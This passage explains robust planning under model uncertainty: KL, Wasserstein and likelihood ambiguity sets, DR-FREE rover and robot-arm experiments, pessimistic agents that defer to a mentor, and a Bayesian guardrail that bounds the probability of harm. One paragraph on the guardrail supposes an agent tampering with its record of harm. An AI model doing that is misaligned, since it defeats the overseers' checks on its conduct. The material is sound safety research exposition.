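Statisticians and operations researchers study the same min-max problem under the name distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The set of distributions with a given mean and variance is very broad. If the robot knows only that its trips average 100 seconds with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of a trip over 115 seconds could be as high as 10%. With a bell curve of the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is about 0.1%.

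This breadth led researchers to build sets around a nominal distribution, with a radius they could shrink as data arrived. A KL set contains every P with D(P ‖ P̂) no greater than the radius. If the nominal chance of damage is p̂, raising it to p requires at least

p ln(p / p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p̂))

nats. The table shows how the reach of a KL set depends on the nominal model.

| Nominal chance of damage | Highest chance within 0.1 nats | Radius needed to reach 20% |
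|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.43 |
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 0.88 |
| 1 in a million | 1.2% | 2.26 |
| Zero | Zero | No finite radius |

A KL set lets the opponent greatly increase the probability of a rare outcome, but only if that outcome has positive probability under the nominal model. When the nominal probability of damage is one in a million, a radius of 0.1 nats lets the opponent multiply it by about 12,000. But if the nominal probability is zero, the logarithm of p/p̂ is infinite for any positive p, so the opponent can't damage any parcels. The version that penalizes KL divergence instead of capping it has the same limit, because exponential tilting multiplies each nominal probability, so a zero probability stays zero.

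The obvious remedy is to give every listed outcome a small positive probability. This works well for the robot once someone has listed damage, but it is easy to forget when the probabilities come directly from data. If the robot uses the observed frequencies from 20 safe trips as its nominal model, damage has a probability of zero.

The problem is worse with continuous quantities. A nominal distribution made from 50 recorded trip times puts all its probability on those 50 values, and the distributions in a KL set around it can differ only in the weights they give those values. None of them allows a trip of 104.3 seconds unless the robot has already recorded one. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) concludes more generally that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL set around sampled data contains it with probability zero.

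Planning for the worst case also fails to cover some errors in the noise level. In the continuous-time models of Hansen and colleagues, the opponent can change the direction in which the system drifts but not the size of its random fluctuations. To see why, suppose the robot's sensor errors have a standard deviation of 10 instead of the modelled 5. The divergence is then about 0.8 nats per reading, or 800 nats over a thousand independent readings, and the total grows without limit as the readings become more frequent. Hansen and colleagues accept this restriction because they want to guard against models that are hard to distinguish from the nominal one with limited data. A noise level that is set too low is easy to detect in a long enough record, so testing the model may deal with it better than planning for the worst case.

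### Reversing the divergence, or moving probability

Whether a divergence set can include models that allow outcomes the nominal model rules out depends on the order of the two distributions. Kuhn and colleagues also describe sets based on D(P̂ ‖ P), which they call likelihood sets. If the nominal model rules out damage, giving damage a probability p while keeping the other outcomes in proportion produces a reversed divergence of −ln(1 − p). A radius of 0.1 then allows a damage probability of up to 9.5%, and a radius of 0.22 allows up to 20%.

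Under the reversed version, the set contains models that could plausibly have produced the data. After 20 safe trips, a model with a 9.5% breakage rate is within a radius of 0.1, because it gives those trips a probability of about 14%. With a likelihood set, a short clean record can therefore count as weak evidence of safety. In the usual order, a model with breakages is infinitely far from one without them, because a single broken parcel would refute the model without breakages.

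Another option is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. A radius of 0.1 allows a damage probability of up to 10%, even when the nominal probability is zero. But Kuhn and colleagues note that most of the literature on total variation sets adds a rule excluding anything the nominal model rules out. A designer who wants the robot to consider new outcomes has to check for that rule.

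Wasserstein sets are defined by how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. The distance between them is the least total work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a grain takes more work the farther it goes. The designer first has to specify how far apart any two outcomes are.

Suppose that on time and late are 1 unit apart, and that damaged is 2 units from each. Moving 5% of the probability from on time to damaged takes 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 units, so a radius of 0.1 allows 5% damage from a nominal model that gives it zero. Reaching 20% takes a radius of 0.4. The exact nominal probability hardly matters. If it is 0.1% instead of zero, a radius of 0.1 allows 5.1%. *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) recommends Wasserstein sets for rare events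 because, at any positive radius, they include distributions that give some probability to any outcome in the space that is a finite distance away.

Wasserstein sets can also produce more believable worst cases. Under a reversed KL divergence, moving 10% of the probability to trips one second longer than any on record counts as the same size of change as moving it to trips an hour longer. Under a Wasserstein distance, the move to an hour longer counts as a much larger change. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) compared the worst-case distributions from the two methods, after setting each radius so that the set would contain the true distribution more than 95% of the time. It found the Wasserstein distributions more reasonable and realistic.

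For a trip time, seconds are a natural unit of distance. The distance between a late parcel and a broken one is much less clear, and it affects what the opponent does. With the losses used above, if the designer places "damaged" 2 units from "on time", an opponent with a limited radius breaks parcels, because that adds the most loss per unit of distance. If the distance is above about 3.1 units, the opponent delays parcels instead, and the worst case contains no more damage than the nominal model. A designer who uses a Wasserstein set therefore doesn't have to assign damage a probability, but still has to choose how far it is from the other outcomes.

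### A worst case for each corridor

The robot can still choose badly when the set contains the true model. In the earlier example, the nominal model gives the short corridor a 0.1% damage rate, but the true rate is 20%. A KL radius of 0.9 nats is enough to include the true model. If the designer puts that radius around both corridors, the worst-case loss is 1.71 in the short corridor and 2.30 in the long one, where the opponent makes nearly every trip late. The robot therefore still takes the short corridor. Its true expected loss there is 1.55, which is within the guaranteed bound of 1.71 but higher than the 0.98 it would have had in the long corridor.

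If both corridors have KL sets of the same radius, the robot doesn't switch to the long corridor until that radius reaches about 1.4 nats. With equal Wasserstein sets and the distances above, a radius of 0.4 adds 1.36 to each corridor's loss, so the robot still chooses the short one. The robot switches at a much smaller radius if the designer trusts the long corridor's model more than the short one's. For example, if the robot has used the long corridor for years and its model of that corridor needs no set, a KL radius of 0.36 nats around the short corridor's model is enough to make it switch. Using one radius for every action can therefore waste much of the protection.

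Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove a related result about simple bets. Suppose the robot cares only whether the parcel breaks, and the chance of breakage is at least as high in the long corridor as in the short one under all its structured models. Then, for any positive penalty on divergence, their criterion still ranks the short corridor at least as high. Robust planning of this kind can make a robot accept some lateness to avoid a possible large loss, but it can't detect that the robot's models have the two corridors the wrong way round.

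Supporters of robust control don't claim that it protects against every surprise. Hansen and colleagues state that a limit on divergence restricts the form a model's errors can take. Within that limit, robust control protects an agent even when nobody knows which error has occurred. If the nominal model gave damage a small chance and the radius was suitable, it could have kept the robot out of the short corridor before the first parcel broke.

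The limit matters most for the original robot, whose only outcomes were "on time" and "late". A Wasserstein opponent with an unlimited radius could make every delivery late, but it could not move probability to a "damaged" outcome, because there was none. It also could not represent the robot knocking over a patient and still delivering on time. In H-infinity control, the equivalent gap is an error that the designer did not list among the quantities to keep small. A larger radius does not help in any of these cases, and it may give the robot another reason to choose the short corridor if the long one is more exposed to delays.

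## Active inference with a worst case over models

Robust planning and active inference both use KL divergence and exponential weighting, so they are easier to combine than one might expect. The first attempts gave a planner a parameter for how much to rely on its model. In 2025 a team that included Karl Friston built a worst case over models into the free energy.

### Free-energy planners with a pessimism setting

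Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, showed that one formula covers optimistic, neutral and pessimistic planning. If Q(x) is the probability of outcome x and U(x) is its utility, the value of a gamble is

(1/α) ln Σ Q(x) e^(αU(x))

Suppose an outcome is worth either 0 or −10, with equal probability. As α approaches zero, the formula gives the ordinary average, −5. At α = 1 it gives −0.7, and at α = −1 it gives −9.3. It approaches the best outcome as α goes to infinity and the worst as α goes to negative infinity. For negative α, the formula is Hansen and Sargent's robust score with its sign reversed, and their penalty parameter θ equals −1/α.

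A planner can use a different α at each point in a decision tree. In backgammon, for example, it would use a very large α for its own moves, zero for the dice and a very negative α for its opponent's moves. Ortega and Braun recover the standard decision rules for such games this way.

Grau-Moya and colleagues applied the same idea to the agent's model. Their agent has a Bayesian belief about how its actions change the world, and the setting, which they call β, distorts that belief towards good or bad cases. Each nat of divergence from the original belief adds a penalty. A second setting controls how precisely the agent carries out its plans.

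One experiment used a grid world with a goal worth 1 point and holes that lose 1 point. Some tiles push the agent to a neighbouring tile with probabilities it doesn't know. Optimistic agents planned routes across these tiles, and pessimistic ones planned routes around them. The setting for movement precision also affected the route. A pessimistic agent with imprecise movements took a wide corridor, whereas one with precise movements took a narrow, shorter one. A designer can therefore adjust caution about the model separately from caution about imprecise movements.

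The effect of β fades as the agent learns, because a belief that has narrowed to a single model leaves nothing to distort. This is good if the agent has settled on the right model. But a Bayesian agent with only wrong models also becomes certain of one of them, as the robot did with its 103-second estimate, and then loses its protection while still wrong. A pessimistic agent that stays off the unknown tiles also never gets the data that would show they are safe. The learning experiment used only positive values of β, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

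### Three models in DR-FREE

*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* distinguishes the free energy in these planners, which trades utility against a limit on information, from the variational free energy of active inference. In *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making*, Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues (2025) added a worst case over models to the variational kind, in a method they call DR-FREE.

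It involves three models of what happens after an action:

- The environment, p, is what really happens. The agent doesn't know it.
- The trained model, p̄, is the agent's best account of the environment, from a simulator or from past data.
- The generative model, q, is a reference that the agent tries to match. In the rover experiments it is a narrow bell curve centred on the destination.

Calling q the "generative model" is confusing because in most active inference work that term means the agent's account of how the world works, which here is the trained model. When q encodes a destination, it serves as the agent's preferences, so "goal model" is a clearer name.

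Shafiei and colleagues also use "ambiguity" in the economists' sense, for doubt about which model is right.

### From a worst case to a policy

For each state and action, the designer draws an ambiguity set around the trained model. It contains every p with D(p ‖ p̄) no greater than a radius η, and η can differ from one action to the next. An imagined opponent picks the member of the set that maximises

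D(p ‖ q) + Σ p(x) c(x)

where c(x) is the cost of ending up in state x. If the agent plans several steps ahead, c(x) also includes the lowest free energy it can reach from x onwards.

This is harder than the opponent's problem in ordinary robust planning. There the loss is linear in p, but here p also appears inside a logarithm. The solution is to split the divergence from q into two parts. Define

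ℓ(x) = ln( p̄(x) / q(x) ) + c(x)

The opponent's objective then equals D(p ‖ p̄) + Σ p(x) ℓ(x). Its maximum lies on the edge of the set, where the first part is exactly η. Only the second part remains, and it is linear, so exponential tilting applies as before. The largest value of the second part is

c̃ = min over θ ≥ 0 of [ θ ln Σ p̄(x) e^(ℓ(x)/θ) + θη ]

At θ = 0, the bracket stands for the largest ℓ(x) possible under the trained model. θ is again the penalty on the opponent, and the minimisation finds the value that matches the chosen radius. This is a convex problem in one variable, so standard software can solve it, and the agent never has to work out the worst model.

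The sum η + c̃ is the cost of ambiguity. Adding the direct cost of the action, c(u), gives the policy:

π(u) ∝ q(u) exp( −η(u) − c̃(u) − c(u) )

Here q(u) is a prior over actions, which the rover experiments leave uniform.

The delivery robot example shows how the radius affects the cost of ambiguity. Suppose only trip time matters, and the robot's goal model is a bell curve with an average of 95 seconds. Its trained model predicts an average of 100 seconds in the short corridor and 105 in the long one. All three curves have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, so the gap between the predicted average and the goal average is one standard deviation for the short corridor and two for the long one. The cost of ambiguity then simplifies to ½(gap + √(2η))², with the gap measured in standard deviations.

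| Radius, short corridor | Radius, long corridor | Cost, short | Cost, long | Probability of going short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 8% |

As in ordinary robust planning, the robot moves to the long corridor only if the short one has the larger radius. Equal radii here strengthen its preference for the short corridor.

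A novelty term draws an agent toward poorly known actions, whereas a larger radius in DR-FREE makes an action less likely, other things being equal. Shafiei and colleagues prove that doubt about the model can never improve the free energy an agent can guarantee. Their objective has no novelty term, so the agent has no incentive to find out whether its doubts are justified.

### Rovers with a distorted model

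Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on small wheeled rovers in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory that provides both real robots and a simulator. A rover had to cross a 3 by 2 metre arena to reach a destination without hitting obstacles. Its cost function rose steeply around each obstacle.

The researchers deliberately biased the training data. They drove a rover with random commands and added a tenth of its current position to each next position they recorded. One metre from the centre of the arena, the error is 10 centimetres, although a rover moves less than 1 centimetre in a time step. They trained the model in three stages, each with more of this biased data.

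With DR-FREE, the rover reached its destination safely in every run at every stage. The comparison agent also minimised free energy, but without an ambiguity set. It crashed unless the direct path was clear, and letting it plan up to 50 steps ahead didn't help.

The comparison agent drove in a straight line and crashed because its penalty for being far from the goal was much larger than its penalty for obstacles. The bias in the data seems to have caused the failures, even though this imbalance suggests a poor cost function rather than a wrong model. When the correct model replaced the trained one, the rover completed the task even with a radius of zero.

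The radius in these experiments was very large. The researchers set it to D(q ‖ p̄), the divergence of the goal model from the trained model's prediction, and capped it at 100 nats. At that cap, the set includes bell curves centred 14 standard deviations from the trained model's prediction. The real dynamics were always inside the set, as the guarantee requires. When the researchers cut the radius by 90%, the real dynamics were sometimes outside the set, but the rover still completed the task.

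They also compared DR-FREE with maximum diffusion (MaxDiff), a reinforcement learning method that encourages an agent to spread out over the states it can reach. They ran MaxDiff from 12 starting conditions at each setting. When MaxDiff planned two steps ahead, it reached the goal at most half the time. DR-FREE, using a generative model built from MaxDiff at that same setting, succeeded every time without planning ahead. MaxDiff also succeeded every time with a horizon of 20 steps and enough samples, although with some erratic movement near the goal, so DR-FREE's advantage here was that it didn't need a well-chosen horizon.

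Because the policy has an explicit form, an observer can infer a rover's costs from its movements. Shafiei and colleagues did this with 16 candidate features and recovered a map that closely resembled the true obstacle costs. Rovers that used the recovered map also reached the goal. This could be useful for auditing a robot, but the method recovers only the total cost, so an auditor can't tell whether the robot avoids a place because the place is costly or because the radius is large there.

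### How a larger radius caused a crash

In another test, the researchers increased the radius by 50% while the rover was just to the right of an obstacle. With the original radius, the policy favoured driving towards the bottom of the arena, which would have avoided the obstacle. With the larger radius, the rover drove towards the bottom left, into the obstacle.

This follows from the policy's formula, where obstacles matter only through c̃, which can never exceed the largest ℓ(x) that the trained model allows. As the radius η grows, c̃ levels off, and the differences in η between actions eventually outweigh everything else. In this experiment the radius was smallest near the goal, so the rover headed there regardless of obstacles.

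To illustrate the switch with invented numbers, suppose driving through the obstacle has a radius of 40 nats and other terms totalling 30, while driving around it has a radius of 50 and other terms totalling 17. The totals are 70 and 67, and the policy favours the lower one, going around, by about 20 to 1. If both radii rise by half and the other terms have levelled off, the totals become 90 and 92, and the policy favours the obstacle by about 7 to 1. The crash came from scaling up unequal radii, which widened the gap between them from 10 to 15 nats. Adding 20 nats to both radii would have changed nothing, because equal additions cancel when the probabilities are normalised.

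This test also ran without the 100-nat cap. The cap gives equal radii to all actions that reach it, so it may have hidden some of the unevenness. It is therefore hard to know how much of the change came from the extra 50%.

Shafiei and colleagues describe the rover as accepting a physical risk to avoid a mismatch with its model, and warn that risk aversion is not the same as avoiding obstacles. This is correct but incomplete, because their radius is also a strange measure of mismatch. It grows with distance from the goal, whereas the bias in the training data grows with distance from the centre of the arena. The radius therefore doesn't follow the model's errors, and in practice it acts as a second preference for reaching the goal. Raising it to make the rover more careful would instead strengthen that preference.

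### The simulated Ant

A second experiment used the Ant, a standard simulated robot with four legs, 29 state variables and 8 action variables. The robot has to move forward for 1,000 steps, and an episode ends early if its body gets too high or too low. The model was a neural network trained on 10,000 data points from random movements. Nobody added a bias this time, so the errors were the ordinary ones of a learned model.

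In 30 episodes per method, the Ant never failed with DR-FREE. It failed in 6% of episodes with the same agent with its radius set to zero, 20% with MaxDiff, and 23% with NN-MPPI, a planner that samples many action sequences and weights them by cost. DR-FREE also had the highest average return, and its lead was larger than the other methods' standard deviations.

Those percentages correspond to about two, six and seven failures. Two failures against none could easily be chance, so the failure rates alone are weak evidence of what the radius contributed. The difference in returns is stronger evidence, but it has another possible explanation. The radius in this experiment measured how far the predicted forward speed was from 1 metre per second, so it gave the Ant an extra incentive to walk forward. Setting the radius to zero removed both this incentive and the protection against model errors.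 MaxDiff and NN-MPPI planned only two steps ahead.

A cleaner test would compare DR-FREE with an agent that has no ambiguity set but gets the same pull towards forward motion from an ordinary cost.

### Learning the model while acting

DR-FREE needs a trained model and a cost function before it starts. Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Based Robust Control*, removed this requirement by combining DR-FREE with MaxDiff. Their agent stores its experience and trains neural networks on it to predict the dynamics and the costs. Its generative model uses the predicted next state with a wider spread, which encourages exploration.

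On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the trained agent reached its target in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 of 20 for MaxDiff. The researchers also trained a policy for a Franka robot arm in simulation, then used it on the real arm without further tuning. The arm picked up a cube and put it down elsewhere, lifting it over an obstacle when one was in the way. The researchers describe two representative runs on the real arm but give no success rate.

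They also varied the radius in the obstacle task, running five trials at each value. A trial counted as a success if the arm reached the goal and stayed at least 7 centimetres from the centre of every obstacle.

| Multiple of the default radius | Success rate | Average cost, relative to the default |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 60% | 9.50 |
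| 1,000 | 20% | 56.8 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 148 |

As the radius grew, the arm moved more directly towards its goal and collided more often. The rover failed in the same way, probably for the same reason, since the default radius in both tasks depends on how far the predicted state is from the desired one. The arm's performance declined gradually, though, and a designer who was wrong by a factor of two in the safe direction would have lost almost nothing. The arm also succeeded every time with no radius at all, so the protection had no collisions to prevent in this task, although it nearly halved the cost.

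### Uncertainty about the goal model

An agent can also aim for the wrong reference. In *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, Shafiei, Rodrigues and Russo (2026) consider an agent that knows the dynamics exactly but is unsure of the reference q. The opponent now chooses q, within a radius of a nominal q̄, to maximize D(p ‖ q).

This change makes the inner problem non-convex. In the original version, the difficult term in the objective, D(p ‖ p̄), was constant on the boundary of the set. Here the set limits D(q ‖ q̄), which doesn't appear in the objective, so no term becomes constant there. If r is the ratio of q to q̄, the opponent has to minimise the average of ln r. Because the logarithm is concave, this problem can have many local minima, which need not be global.

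Their remedy is to write the logarithm as a difference of two convex functions:

ln r = r ln r − ( r ln r − ln r )

They then use a Frank–Wolfe algorithm, which at each step replaces the objective with a linear approximation, finds the best point in the set for that approximation, and moves part of the way there. They state that it converges to a solution, but the proof they sketch shows only that it reaches a point where no small change improves the objective. In a non-convex problem, such a point may not be the worst case, and the agent would then prepare for a milder case than the worst one its radius allows.

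The worst case also depends heavily on the assumption that r never falls below some fixed positive number. Suppose the robot's preferences give damage a probability of 0.001 and its model predicts some damage. Without the assumption, the opponent could cut that 0.001 almost to zero using only about 0.001 nats of its budget, and the divergence would grow without limit as it did so. The assumption was introduced to prove convergence, but in this example it would also determine how severely the robot treats damage.

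The method kept a pendulum balanced upright over 100 simulations, with q̄ centred on the upright position and a radius that increased with speed and torque. The test didn't include an agent without the protection, so it doesn't show whether the protection was necessary.

A robust goal model could help if the designer had remembered to account for damage but had been too lenient about it. The original robot would not benefit, because its model predicts no damage at all.

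### Hazards missing from the cost function

In the rover and arm experiments, the designers put the obstacles in the cost function, so the agents knew exactly what to avoid but had distorted or imperfect knowledge of how they moved. This is a realistic problem for a robot with worn wheels or a badly calibrated camera, and DR-FREE handles it well when the radius is suitable. Shafiei and colleagues acknowledge that the radius is an input and suggest that future versions estimate it.

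Avoiding an unlisted obstacle would be a different test, because the rover would succeed only if the radius happened to be large there. With the radius used, an unlisted obstacle near the destination would be where the agent is most confident in its model.

Like any KL set in this order, the ambiguity set excludes outcomes to which the trained model gives zero probability. DR-FREE also bars the opponent from using outcomes to which q gives zero probability, because the free energy could otherwise be infinite. If a designer set the preference for damaged parcels to exactly zero, meaning that damage must never happen, the robot would therefore not prepare for damage. A very small positive preference avoids the problem.

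The closest that any of this work comes to a missing hazard is a theorem by Jesawada and colleagues about errors in the cost function. They treat the running total of costs as one more variable that the opponent can distort. If the cost at each step may be wrong by up to Δ, and the running total has noise with a standard deviation of σ, the agent is protected once the radius increases by

Δ² / (2σ²)

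With σ = 1, for instance, allowing for costs that are wrong by up to 2 requires another 2 nats. The designer doesn't have to specify what the extra cost consists of, so in principle it could include both broken parcels and injured patients, even if the designer had thought of neither.

The designer still has to decide where the allowance applies. A larger allowance for the short corridor would work, but the designer would need a reason to suspect that corridor in particular, and the original robot's records wouldn't provide one.

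## The view that an agent should be pessimistic across many models and defer to a mentor

A designer who draws an ambiguity set around one nominal model has to know roughly where that model is weak. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that doesn't need this knowledge. It starts with a very large collection of models and plans for the worst of those that are still probable. When a mentor might do better, the agent lets the mentor choose the action. The mentor can be a person or a policy that people already trust.

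### Which models count

The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then adds models to a set, most probable first, until their total weight exceeds a fraction β. Within that set, it solves

max over policies of [ min over models in the set of expected future reward ]

where rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the robot has three models of the short corridor, and only the third contains the bad join in the floor.

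| Model | Weight | Expected reward, short corridor | Expected reward, long corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound floor, light traffic | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Sound floor, heavy traffic | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Bad join | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

With β = 0.90, the first two models are enough, because their weights add up to 0.95. The worst expected reward across them is 0.80 in the short corridor and 0.60 in the long one, so the robot takes the short corridor and ignores the hazard. With β = 0.96, the robot needs all three models. The worst expected reward in the short corridor then drops to 0.20, so the robot takes the long one.

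A robot that averaged over the same models would expect about 0.88 from the short corridor and would switch only if the bad join had at least about 44% of the weight. For the pessimistic robot, 5% is enough, and a model's exact weight makes no difference once the model is in the set.

### When the agent asks

The mentor's trips give a pessimistic robot evidence about places it would otherwise avoid. Before each action, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to their weights. It works out how much reward that mentor would get in that world, and defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also defers if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

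Suppose β is 0.96, the robot is sure that the mentor would take the short corridor, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything up to 2. The robot then defers on about 15% of deliveries. Suppose also that it can record breakages, which are impossible under the first two models and have a one-in-five chance per trip under the third. After two safe trips under the mentor's control, the third model's weight is about 3% and the robot starts using the short corridor by itself. If the bad join is real, the chance of two safe trips is 64%. With β = 0.999, the robot needs 18 safe trips, which would take about 120 deliveries at the same rate of deferral. The chance of 18 safe trips with a real bad join is only 1.8%.

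Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's, and that the probability of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, choosing heads gives a reward of 1, choosing tails gives a reward of ½, and the mentor decides by tossing a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

These results hold only in the limit. Lost reward after a finite time can't be bounded in environments this general, because an agent might fall into a trap before it has learned anything. A designer who sets β very high therefore can't tell how long the agent will keep asking the mentor.

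### Why the agent avoids unprecedented events

The main safety result covers dangers that nobody has described. For any event that has never happened, such as the robot entering the short corridor, there is a model that behaves exactly like the true world until the event happens and then gives zero reward forever. No evidence gathered before the event can distinguish the two. If β is high enough, this model stays in the agent's set of models, and the worst-case value of causing the event is zero. The agent then does something else, or defers to the mentor if every option looks that bad.

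Let w be the twin's prior weight. The probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β) / w

In principle, this could protect even the original robot, whose only outcomes were "on time" and "late". Suppose the mentor controlled the robot's first deliveries and used the long corridor for all of them. One possible model fits all of those deliveries but predicts that every parcel will be late once the robot has entered the short corridor. Under that model, the short corridor's risk is 2.30 nats and the long corridor's is 0.31. A robot that ranked the corridors by their worst-case expected free energy would choose the long one, even though nobody had thought of breakages or believed the model's prediction.

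Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses almost the same threat to control AIXI, but it must give the threat most of the weight because AIXI averages over worlds. For a pessimistic agent, a weight above 1 − β is enough. The threat also stops deterring the agent once the mentor has taken the forbidden action and nothing bad has followed.

This protection requires extreme pessimism. If the twin has a prior weight of one in a million and the designer wants at most a 1% chance of failure, β has to be at least 0.99999999. The guarantee also applies to harmless events, so a robot this cautious might refuse to be the first to use a new lift. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone for a while, so that the true world gains weight before the agent takes over. This helps, but the ratio of the twin's weight to the true world's stays the same, because the same observations support both.

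The theorem also requires the true world to be in the agent's class of models. Cohen and Hutter consider this assumption harmless if the class contains every computable world, but no real agent can calculate with that class. A smaller class makes the calculation easier but the assumption less plausible, especially if, as Demski and Garrabrant argue, an agent has to be smaller than its world. The class must also contain the twins, so its models need enough computing power to detect the event.

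### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an agent's more dangerous actions. The paper compares the guardrail to a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. A majority vote could overrule that member, but if the committee adopts the highest estimate of harm among its members, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

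Because some theories fit the data badly, the guardrail ignores the least plausible ones. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that theory and all more probable ones. In the robot's example, this ratio is 1 for the first model, 0.26 for the second and 0.05 for the third, so the guardrail considers the bad join if α is 0.05 or less. Suppose α is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior weight. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

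true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

The proof relies on the same fact as Cohen and Hutter's theorem, which is that the chance of the truth's weight ever falling to a fraction δ of its starting value is at most δ. For example, if the bad join is real and starts with a weight of 0.05, there is at most a 2% chance that its weight will ever fall to 0.001.

A simpler bound multiplies each theory's weight by its predicted harm, takes the largest result, and divides it by δ times the truth's prior weight. For the robot, with δ = 0.1, this gives an upper bound of 2, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1. A third bound is tighter, but it applies only to independent observations from a fixed source, and only after an unspecified amount of data.

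Bengio and colleagues tested guardrails on a simulated agent with ten possible actions and up to 25 steps. A reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode, so the agent's goal conflicted with its safety. The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, which left the agent with little reward, but it rejected so few when α was close to 1 that the agent often caused an explosion. At intermediate values, the guardrail performed much like one that averaged the theories' harm estimates. However, the experiment drew the true theory from the agent's own prior. Averaging works well under those conditions, while the worst-case approach is meant for agents whose prior may be badly wrong.

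The guardrail needs a variable that represents harm, whereas Cohen and Hutter's agent needs only a reward. An agent might therefore tamper with the record of harm. As long as harm is recorded correctly, the theories "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" predict the same data, so a small enough α will probably keep both. If the "harm occurred" theory treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

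### Asking for help without a prior over worlds

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the prior over worlds with an assumption about similarity, which they call local generalization. They describe each situation as a point in a space of n features. They assume that if the agent copies what the mentor would do in a different situation, its chance of avoiding catastrophe falls by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

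The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of its chances at each step, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own. With similarity alone, if the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, its worst-case regret approaches 1, so it is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the situations into many small regions whose correct actions are unrelated, so asking in one region reveals nothing about the others.

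The outlook improves if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary settings without catastrophes. The agent keeps a weighted list of candidate policies and reduces the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It asks at random now and then. It also asks whenever its situation is far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action it is considering. Over T steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds are

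regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))

number of questions: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

For a million trips and two features, these bounds are a regret of 0.06 and about 250,000 questions. With ten features, they are 0.52 and about 720,000. An agent may do much better than its upper bound, but with ten features the theorem guarantees very little for any realistic number of trips.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also pursue reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. In its example of why such an agent needs help, one unfamiliar action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent can't find out which is which on its own without risking the low reward. With a mentor and local generalization, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's reward goes to zero, and so does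 the rate at which it asks for help.

### Partial descriptions of the world

The guarantees so far require either the true world or the mentor's policy to be on a list. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel's infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to relax this requirement. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, which Appel wrote in 2020 as Diffractor, gives the example of a stream of bits in which every other bit is 0. An agent may be unable to model the whole stream, but it can still learn this regularity. Its hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions with the regularity, and it plans for the worst of them.

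No single bell curve could fit the robot's trip times in a week when the cleaners washed the floor on Friday. But the average trip takes at most 120 seconds on every day of the week. A robot with this hypothesis can plan for 120 seconds without ever finding out about the cleaners.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) suggests a household robot that describes its own movements with ordinary probabilities and the people around it with sets of probabilities. The people may react in any way those sets allow. Regret here is the gap between the agent's reward and the best reward that a true description guarantees. If several descriptions are true, low regret means earning about as much as the highest reward that any of them guarantees.

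Updating a set of distributions takes some care. Appel's introduction describes a game in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible world, the agent gets 1 point for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets half a point if the coin lands tails, whatever it says, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

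Before the toss, the best plan is to always say "tails", which guarantees an average of 0.5, while matching the coin guarantees only 0.25. But if the coin lands heads and the agent considers only what can still happen, either answer might earn nothing, so the agent has no reason to stick to its plan. The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by keeping, for each world, the value the agent would have expected if the coin had landed tails. With those amounts included, saying "tails" still has the better worst case.

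Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). It chooses between two options that give 1 point, the first with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the first option sometimes loses 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent plans for the worse case without assigning a probability to being in a risky world.

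| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
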